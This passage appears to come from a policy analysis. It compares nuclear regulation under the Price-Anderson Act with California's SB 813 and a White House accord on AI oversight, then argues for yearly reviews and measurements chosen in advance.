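| | US nuclear regulation and the Price-Anderson Act | California's SB 813 | White House Accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named body | Nuclear Regulatory Commission | Government Operations Agency | A board committee in each company, none for all six |
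| Information | The commission inspects plants | Annual reports from approved auditors, which may redact them | Whatever each company gives its own auditor |
| Power to act | It can shut down a reactor | It can remove an auditor's approval but not stop a model | None outside the companies |
| Money | About $15 billion in the pool, plus $500 million of insurance per site | None for victims | None for victims |
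| Review | The liability rules expire at the end of 2065 | Annual reports, but no date for reviewing the law | First board reviews planned by 31 January 2027 |

The review date is easy to neglect. AI changes within months, so 2065 is far too late and a year would be more sensible. The legislature should also choose the measurements when it creates the body, before anyone has an interest in the result. For a reporting system, the measurement could be the number of days between discovering a fault and warning every company that might share it. For a market supervisor, it could be the number of hospitals that have switched to their backup system in a drill and kept working. If those figures haven't improved after a year, the legislature should change the body's powers or give the job to someone else.
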